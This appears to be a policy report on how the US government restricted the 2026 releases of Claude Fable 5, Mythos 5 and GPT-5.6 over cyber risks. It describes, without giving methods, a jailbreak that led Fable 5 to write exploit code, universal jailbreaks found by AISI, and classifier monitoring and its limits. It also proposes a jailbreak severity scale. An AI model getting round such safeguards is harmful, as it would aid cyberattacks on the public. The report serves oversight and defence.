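The warning changed minds in the Trump administration, which had wanted little to do with AI safety. In early 2025 Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI, and Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026 the White House was drafting its own AI order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) connected this reversal to the new models.

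The draft order asked developers to let the government see new models first. According to The Daily Beast, a senior White House official told Politico that this was voluntary but all the companies had agreed to it. On May 21 Trump postponed signing, after Sacks argued for a lighter approach. The order he signed on June 2 set up a voluntary review of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. The next day, Bessent told the Senate that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", and disputed that the White House had weakened it (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)).

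Mythos was probably not the only cause, since other developers' models were improving too. But the order closely follows the warning. It singles out models for special treatment based on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The order also confirmed Bessent's place in AI policy. Nine days later, when Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak of another Anthropic model to White House officials, they told him to call Bessent.

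## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

The model was Claude Fable 5. Two days before that conversation, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic had released it to the public and released Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted members of Project Glasswing. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer because its users are defenders who need that kind of help. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic shut off both for every customer after the Commerce Department ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

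Officials had seen the model beforehand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It does not say how many of those hours were the government's. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable. The story does not name the office that gave it.

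### From release to shutdown in four days

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way of prompting the model that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government too. Sources familiar with Amazon told Nolan that Jassy had brought it up on a call about something else, and that White House officials had then sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Another person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber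 capabilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but what they had found is not public.

On Friday morning Bessent, Sean Cairncross (the national cyber director) and Susie Wiles (the White House chief of staff) met other senior officials to decide what to do. That afternoon Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had three calls with about half a dozen officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, warned him that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and by about 10 p.m. customers had lost access.

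By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The first round of talks ended on Tuesday with the order still in force. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Export controls normally keep goods, software and technical knowledge from particular countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can also send a single company a confidential letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the letter to Anthropic as one. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of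 chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to named buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national in the world access to either model, and that Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

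The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". Students, engineers at American banks and Anthropic's own employees therefore lost the right to use the models if they were foreign nationals.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. If it had kept serving Americans, it would also have served foreigners and broken the law, so it shut off access for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to recall a product from the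 American market because it had no law for recalling one directly.

Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* says he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave that fear some factual basis. But the regulation is tied to specific countries, and the firm said that using it to impose a licence requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, was unprecedented.

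It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers send requests to Fable 5 and receive answers over the internet, but the model stays on the company's servers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the legal authorities Lutnick cited were never designed for this kind of access and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also saw a possible conflict with constitutional free speech protections, since courts have treated published computer code as speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, members of the House of Representatives questioned this new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

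Others objected to the choice of tool. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), pointed out that it kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter created the compulsory approval system that Trump's executive order of June 2 had explicitly ruled out. Other developers learned of the new condition from an Axios report about Anthropic, in which an administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would now have to go through the administration.

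### Two accounts of Friday afternoon

A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". In this account, officials urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with the government on a fix. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Another official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

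People close to Anthropic say that the government called at about 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further detail, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. One of them told Cai and Haslett that "there was never any begging — or asking". Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter had given no specifics.

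Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat when officials first tried to reach him. Officials say Anthropic told them he was, and Anthropic says this is false. One source close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request, which came around noon.

The main accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, but the letter came almost three hours later. Officials therefore let their deadline pass, which fits their claim that they kept trying to persuade the company. Anthropic could also have seen these hours as an ultimatum, since the officials had evidently decided what they wanted before the first call. Both sides say Amodei argued about how serious the finding was and did not agree to withdraw the model.

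By its own timings, Anthropic had about 4 hours and 20 minutes of warning between the first call and the binding order. If the 1 p.m. call counts as a formal request, the company had no warning. Amazon had messaged Anthropic about the jailbreak earlier, but had not said that anyone in government saw it as a reason to remove the model.

### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's method had produced nothing new. The company had given other models the same tasks, and it published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic named could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that had been on sale for months.

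Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response to the report seemed "way out of line" with what it contained. Other experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. CyberScoop reported that some specialists saw no evidence that anyone had used a jailbreak to reach the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

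The comparison shows that a criminal who obtained only what Amazon's researchers had obtained would have gained nothing, because cheaper models gave the same help. But it leaves open what the method would have produced on harder targets. Anthropic, which had the best means of checking, says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. No government agency has published its own test.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block anything that looks even slightly suspicious, and calls the harmless requests caught this way a "safety margin". It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and argued that the requests Amazon's method got through all fell within it. In the detailed rules it published in early July, Anthropic classes finding flaws as low-risk if other models can already find them, so its argument is plausible for the flaws. But it classes developing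 exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. Officials therefore had a case on the exploits, since the safeguards had let through something they were meant to stop, even if the result was harmless.

### AISI had already made progress against the safeguards

Some of what alarmed officials in June had already been published when Fable 5 went on sale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the passage about AISI's jailbreak in Fable 5's model card (its safety document). Within hours, AISI had developed a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps.

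Anthropic could still truthfully say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and that model stayed on sale. Anyone who knew both results would have expected somebody to get partly past Fable 5's safeguards soon after release, and would also have known that those safeguards were probably stronger than a competitor's.

### Did anyone ask the experts?

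A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that White House officials had asked the NSA to help review the weaknesses, and that the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, but did not say who ran them or whether they finished before the order was issued.

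But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau and had joined some of the calls with Amodei, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

These statements can all be true, because an interagency review is a formal procedure in which departments comment on a proposed decision, and asking the NSA for a quick opinion is not one. If Amazon called on Thursday night, as Axios reported, the NSA had less than a day between Jassy's call and the letter to give its opinion. The NSA was also not neutral. Nolan cites a Washington Post report that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

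CAISI's contribution is less clear. It belongs to the same department as Lutnick and Kessler and had reviewed Fable 5 before release, but the officials who described the decision to Politico mentioned the NSA and not CAISI. CAISI does appear in later accounts of the repair, which describe events after the models were already offline.

### Where communication failed

By June 9 the testers and Anthropic knew that Fable 5's safeguards could be partly broken, that nobody had broken them in general, and that they were stronger than those on models already for sale. They also knew that a blocked request was not necessarily dangerous. An official who knew this could have asked Amazon on Thursday night whether the method worked on a wide range of tasks and whether other models gave the same answers without it.

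The facts do not seem to have reached the people who made the decision, at least not in a usable form. Cai and Haslett's sources describe officials who came to doubt that the guardrails were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. That would be an odd reaction to a partial jailbreak if the officials had been told to expect one. They may have been briefed without it making an impression, or the testers may not have passed on what they knew.

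Anthropic lacked important information too. It apparently did not know that the NSA wanted export controls, or what the agency had concluded about Amazon's report. It learned officials' views in the calls on Friday, when Amodei assumed he was clearing up a misunderstanding.

Anthropic and the administration would still have disagreed if they had shared all the facts. Everyone involved came to accept that Fable 5 could be jailbroken to some degree. Anthropic considered this normal for the technology, and had disclosed it at launch and prepared for it with several layers of defence. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. But an administration official told Axios that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork", and that it had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

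Anthropic also compared the output of Amazon's method with the output of other models and found no difference, while officials compared the models themselves. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was worse than a large one in GPT-5.5's, because Fable 5 was more capable. The argument has some force, since nobody can be certain within a few hours that a method that has worked once on an easy task will fail on a hard one. But it supports a pause for testing better than a worldwide ban with no end date.

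Officials thought Anthropic's past warnings obliged it to agree to such a pause. They had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and could not understand why he would not take down a model with a known weakness. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety. His criticism is fair because a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic less than the order did. But officials had given Amodei almost no evidence, by his company's account, and were asking him to withdraw a product within 90 minutes because of a flaw that his engineers considered trivial.

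Officials added to the confusion by not objecting before June 9. Anthropic treated their silence as permission, while officials thought they had set expectations. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release as the first test of the June 2 order. Neither side appears to have written down what would happen if somebody found a jailbreak in the first week.

### The Pentagon's designation and other old quarrels

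Relations between Anthropic and the government had been bad since the winter. When talks over the Pentagon's use of Claude failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. Cai and Haslett date it to March 3, while Just Security places it in February, when the dispute came to a head. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

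Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute had influenced the June order. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the officials who imposed the order included Bessent, who had helped repair relations in April. But the dispute probably affected how each side interpreted the other. One administration official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance although "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and that the company had now let those colleagues down. Officials who already suspect a company of bad faith are more likely to interpret a technical objection as a refusal.

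A newer dispute was over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Nolan. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press reports suggested this was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The White House told Axios it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the customer without any such threat.

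Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Those suspicions would explain why the order also restricted Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to restrict a model that had fewer safeguards to break and went only to selected partners. They would also explain why the order used a regulation about foreign military intelligence, which fits a worry about Chinese access much better than a flaw in a classifier.

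Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak and the order. If Chinese access was one of the reasons for the order, the company spent Friday afternoon answering only part of the government's case. The warning could also be counted from weeks earlier, when officials first raised the Korean customer. But that complaint was about one customer, and Anthropic had not yet released the two models at that point, so it had little reason to expect a worldwide order against them.

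### How the models came back

Broad consultation took place only after the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the NSA and Commerce, including CAISI, took part in technical talks. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, became more involved as the talks turned technical, and could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

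According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

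Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed. CAISI has not given its own account publicly, and it stopped publishing reviews of American models that month.

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentioned "significant progress" but allowed only Mythos 5 to return, and only for selected organisations. The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could control who used it. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies were satisfied with Fable 5 but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. The Pentagon, which was in court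 against Anthropic, therefore had a say in whether the company could sell its main product.

*Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". The order had lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

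### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute had shown that officials and developers had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

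To place a jailbreak on the scale, an assessor scores it on four measures and adds up the scores:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for help that would significantly speed up an expert, with severe consequences.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same method works.
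3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. It scores zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise it, for example if the flaw will take a long time to repair, but cannot lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is critical, and one that yields a standard tutorial example is informational.

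Amazon's finding shows how much a score can depend on the first measure. The table gives the finding two scores, one based on Anthropic's comparison tests and one assuming the NSA was right that the method could remove the guardrails.

| Measure | On Anthropic's tests | If the NSA was right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because other models gave the same help | High, because attackers would reach abilities that no other model offers |
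| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Uncertain, since only one flaw came with exploit code |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low if only Amazon had the method, higher if the other companies found it too |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, possibly critical |

The public evidence supports the middle column. It includes named models and a specific task that other laboratories can repeat, whereas the NSA's view is known only from unnamed officials. A score of CJS-0 would not have justified withdrawing the model. But the scale would not have settled the argument on June 12, because the two sides disagreed about the measure that determines the result. They would have known from it which test to run, and Anthropic says its comparison was already under way that day.

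The scale has a weakness that favours developers. Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been very serious, while one that reveals it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for old flaws, but the comparison also includes other companies' AI models. If several developers release models with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it gains an attacker little, even though the danger to the public has grown.

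Someone also has to score jailbreaks on Anthropic's scale. A developer has the model and the engineers to do it, but also a strong interest in a low score. CNAS proposed a similar scale a few days earlier, with CAISI and the NSA running the process. They would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and then match the government's response to the risk. Unlike Anthropic's scale, CNAS's also measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or through a long task, as one of its four measures. AISI's work on Fable 5 had progressed from single answers to long tasks within days.

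### What Anthropic promised

When the order ended, Anthropic set out four commitments to the government, some of which continued things it was already doing:

- It will give designated agencies more early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own technical staff will work with the government's testers.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and tell the relevant officials. It will let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on threats before publication.
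- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

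The second commitment is the most relevant to the failure in June. If Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to CAISI on the day it arrived, along with the results from other models, officials might have heard about the jailbreak from the developer, with some context. More early access would have helped less, because the government had already had access to Fable 5 for weeks. The terms also let Anthropic decide whether a jailbreak is "significant" and set no specific deadline for reporting one.

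The government announced no commitments of its own, such as to show a developer its evidence before issuing an order, to name an official who could speak for all the agencies, or to allow more than an afternoon for a reply. Sources told Axios in July that a process for approving future models, with clear standards and timelines, still needed a lot of work.

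## GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request, June 2026

While Anthropic was still negotiating in Washington over Fable 5, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, which officials considered just as powerful. It comes in three versions. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to all three. The public got access on July 9.

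### What officials saw and what they asked for

OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said these contacts began before Anthropic withdrew its models. It is unclear how much of this contact was testing and how much was briefing.

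The White House's national cyber director's office and science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models under the June 2 executive order. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

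Test results partly support that comparison. AISI reports in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. But the security company Irregular found Sol's cyberattack skills only equal to or slightly better than those of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to everyone. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but could not turn them into a complete working attack.

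Altman told staff about the request on Wednesday, June 24. According to The Information, he said agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder. It said the company was starting, at the government's request, with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials had received a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives OpenAI's description of a process in between, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. The memo is probably closest to the truth, because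 Axios also reported that the government had to approve each customer.

After a month of previews, OpenAI knew that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve individual customers or limit their number to around 20. In its statement, the company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Officials said little in public. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNN the administration was continuing to collaborate with developers on "shared approaches". Neither the government nor OpenAI published the request, the names of the customers or the criteria for choosing them.

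### What changed in 13 days

CAISI tested the model further during the limited phase. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman later said that officials had flagged concerns and that OpenAI had made "many changes", according to The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026). Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he did not say what they were.

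OpenAI probably tightened Sol's cyber safeguards during the review, judging by the safety documents it published at each end of the phase. The July document's opening summary says these safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The summary in June's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has no such claim. OpenAI presents the stricter blocking as a more conservative approach, but it was comparing Sol with older models, not with the June preview, so some of that blocking may have been there from the start.

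The July document also mentions new steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions". These steps would have addressed one of the officials' worries, reported by DW, that Russian or Chinese military and intelligence services could exploit the flaws such models find.

The safeguard that monitors conversations caught 81.6 percent of the cyber misuse in OpenAI's test set in June and about the same share, 80.6 percent, in July. Either the extra blocking came from another layer of the safeguards, or the test set did not capture it.

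The stricter safeguards also block some harmless requests, so OpenAI lets users send a blocked request to a weaker model instead. Anthropic had accepted much the same tradeoff to bring back Fable 5, and after their reviews both companies have models that refuse more ordinary requests.

The July document reports that OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best it found succeeded in 10 percent of tasks at first and in none after repairs. AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some worked through long tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

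AISI could read the monitoring system's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request, which a real attacker could not do. Even so, these findings are worse than anything publicly known about Fable 5, for which no tester had reported a universal jailbreak before its release. The administration had forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow jailbreak, yet it allowed the release of GPT-5.6. Officials may have learned by July that every frontier model has this weakness. OpenAI's willingness to wait may also have reassured them.

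Americans can read what British testers found, but not what their own government found through CAISI. OpenAI's April document on GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's cyber tests. The cyber chapter on GPT-5.6 has no such section, although the release had waited for CAISI to finish. The omission is consistent with the June instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

### Who decided that it could end

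On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. That night OpenAI announced a July 9 launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* attributes the decision to the Commerce Department, while Smillie reports that OpenAI referred to a green light from US government leadership.

A White House official disputed all of this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies.

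This is legally correct, because the June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing, but it describes what happened poorly. OpenAI had said in June that it did not want this kind of release, so it probably would not have kept the model from most of its customers for 13 days if it had been free to choose. The restriction ended when officials were satisfied. Which official made the final decision is not public, though Altman told CNBC that he had worked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

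### The customers who had to wait

During the preview, the model was available only through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the API, which lets companies build the model into their own software. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock was one of the places that offered access, according to Quartz (2026). ChatGPT users had to wait but kept the older models, so nobody lost a product they were paying for.

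Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes the head of one software company, who wrote that he had been testing GPT-5.6 for months, and another tester, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, who complained of having lost access before the launch. Private companies had therefore been using the model before officials began to approve customers one at a time.

ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the first 20 or so customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a foreign company. Most foreign customers were probably excluded until July 7, when OpenAI said it was "expanding preview access globally now", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On the eve of the launch, 9to5Mac still could not say whether people outside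 the United States would get the model. Notebookcheck (2026) confirmed that they did.

Britain had early access through AISI, but only for testing. No foreign government is publicly known to have received the preview to defend its own networks, the purpose for which Europe's cybersecurity agency was still seeking access to Mythos. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from "cyber defenders" and "global partners". The wait lasted only two weeks, so it did most of them little harm. But in June they could not have known how long it would last, and a bank could not plan its summer security work around a release date.

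### The same problem, handled differently

The administration treated the two models very differently within a single month.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials raised their concern | Three days after public release | Before release |
| What the developer received | A binding order from the Commerce Department | A request from two White House offices |
| Time to respond | About 4 hours and 20 minutes from the first call | At least two days before the planned launch |
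| Effect on existing users | Everyone lost the model that night | Customers kept the older models |
| Kept from the public | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Published criteria | None | None |

The date when officials first raised a concern about GPT-5.6 is not public, so OpenAI's warning time can't be compared exactly with Anthropic's. But OpenAI was clearly less surprised. It could tell its staff in advance, choose partners and prepare a statement, and it never had to shut down a running service.

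Timing explains much of the difference. Delaying a launch does little harm, whereas withdrawing a model disrupts the work of people who already rely on it. Officials had also had two weeks to see the effects of an abrupt order. OpenAI cooperated, but its model went on general release eight days after Anthropic's returned to sale, even though Anthropic had refused the government's first request.

### Was the request voluntary?

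OpenAI agreed to limit the release without a legal order, and Roytburg and Nolan report that it described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But a request is voluntary only if the company can refuse without expecting punishment. OpenAI, with good reason, never tested whether it could.

Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable 5 and received a binding order the same afternoon. The order was still in force when Altman spoke to his staff. An administration official had also said that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick, who had signed the order, called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without approval from government agencies. In Axios's milder account, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

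OpenAI had its own reasons to go slowly. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* notes that the company had earlier limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security teams. In its June statement, OpenAI said that benchmarks could not capture every way of misusing Sol, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It might well have chosen a limited preview without any pressure, but it would almost certainly not have chosen to let officials approve its customers. It accepted that condition while its main rival was under a binding order.

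A request is also harder to challenge than an order. An Anthropic customer could sue over the June 12 order, but a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no government decision to contest, because OpenAI itself had formally chosen to limit the release.

By September, government review had become routine. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's next major model, Astra, and noted that the process was voluntary. "But we of course did it," he said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

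### Cooperation or licensing

Altman has made the best case for the review. He called it "a collaborative back and forth" and the government's technical abilities "impressive", Axios reports. He said officials ran tests and raised problems, and OpenAI dealt with them. He argued that a company that wants to give broad access to a powerful model must be confident in its safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*. He told CNBC that such a process was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly.

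There is reason to be somewhat sceptical of Altman's praise, since he had to deal with the same officials over his next model, and particularly since his company had criticised the arrangement two weeks earlier. But the review does seem to have led to stronger safeguards before the model's public release, which is what pre-deployment access is supposed to achieve.

Critics said the arrangement amounted to a licensing system that Congress had never approved. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan, who quote both men, also raise the concern that without published criteria or an appeal process, the government could favour some companies over others.

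Some of the critics want more regulation. Brad Carson, who heads a political fund that supports AI safety, told CNN that it is proper for the government to recall a dangerous model, but he called its handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The request to OpenAI was more orderly but no less opaque.

Altman's case is strongest on the testing, while his critics are most persuasive about the list of customers. CAISI could test the model without knowing who the customers were, and OpenAI already had a programme for vetting security professionals. Officials may have wanted the names because of their recent dispute with Anthropic over a South Korean company's access to Mythos. Concern about who gets access is legitimate, but officials could have addressed it by publishing a rule about who may not have such models, which would also have let other developers know what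 to expect. A company left off the list could not find out whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

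## From the June 2026 executive order to the confidential testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to write procedures for reviewing new models. About three weeks later, OpenAI's customers waited for GPT-5.6 while officials worked out how to apply the order. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both arrived before the procedures existed. The agencies finished them in August, but the administration decided to show them only to participating companies.

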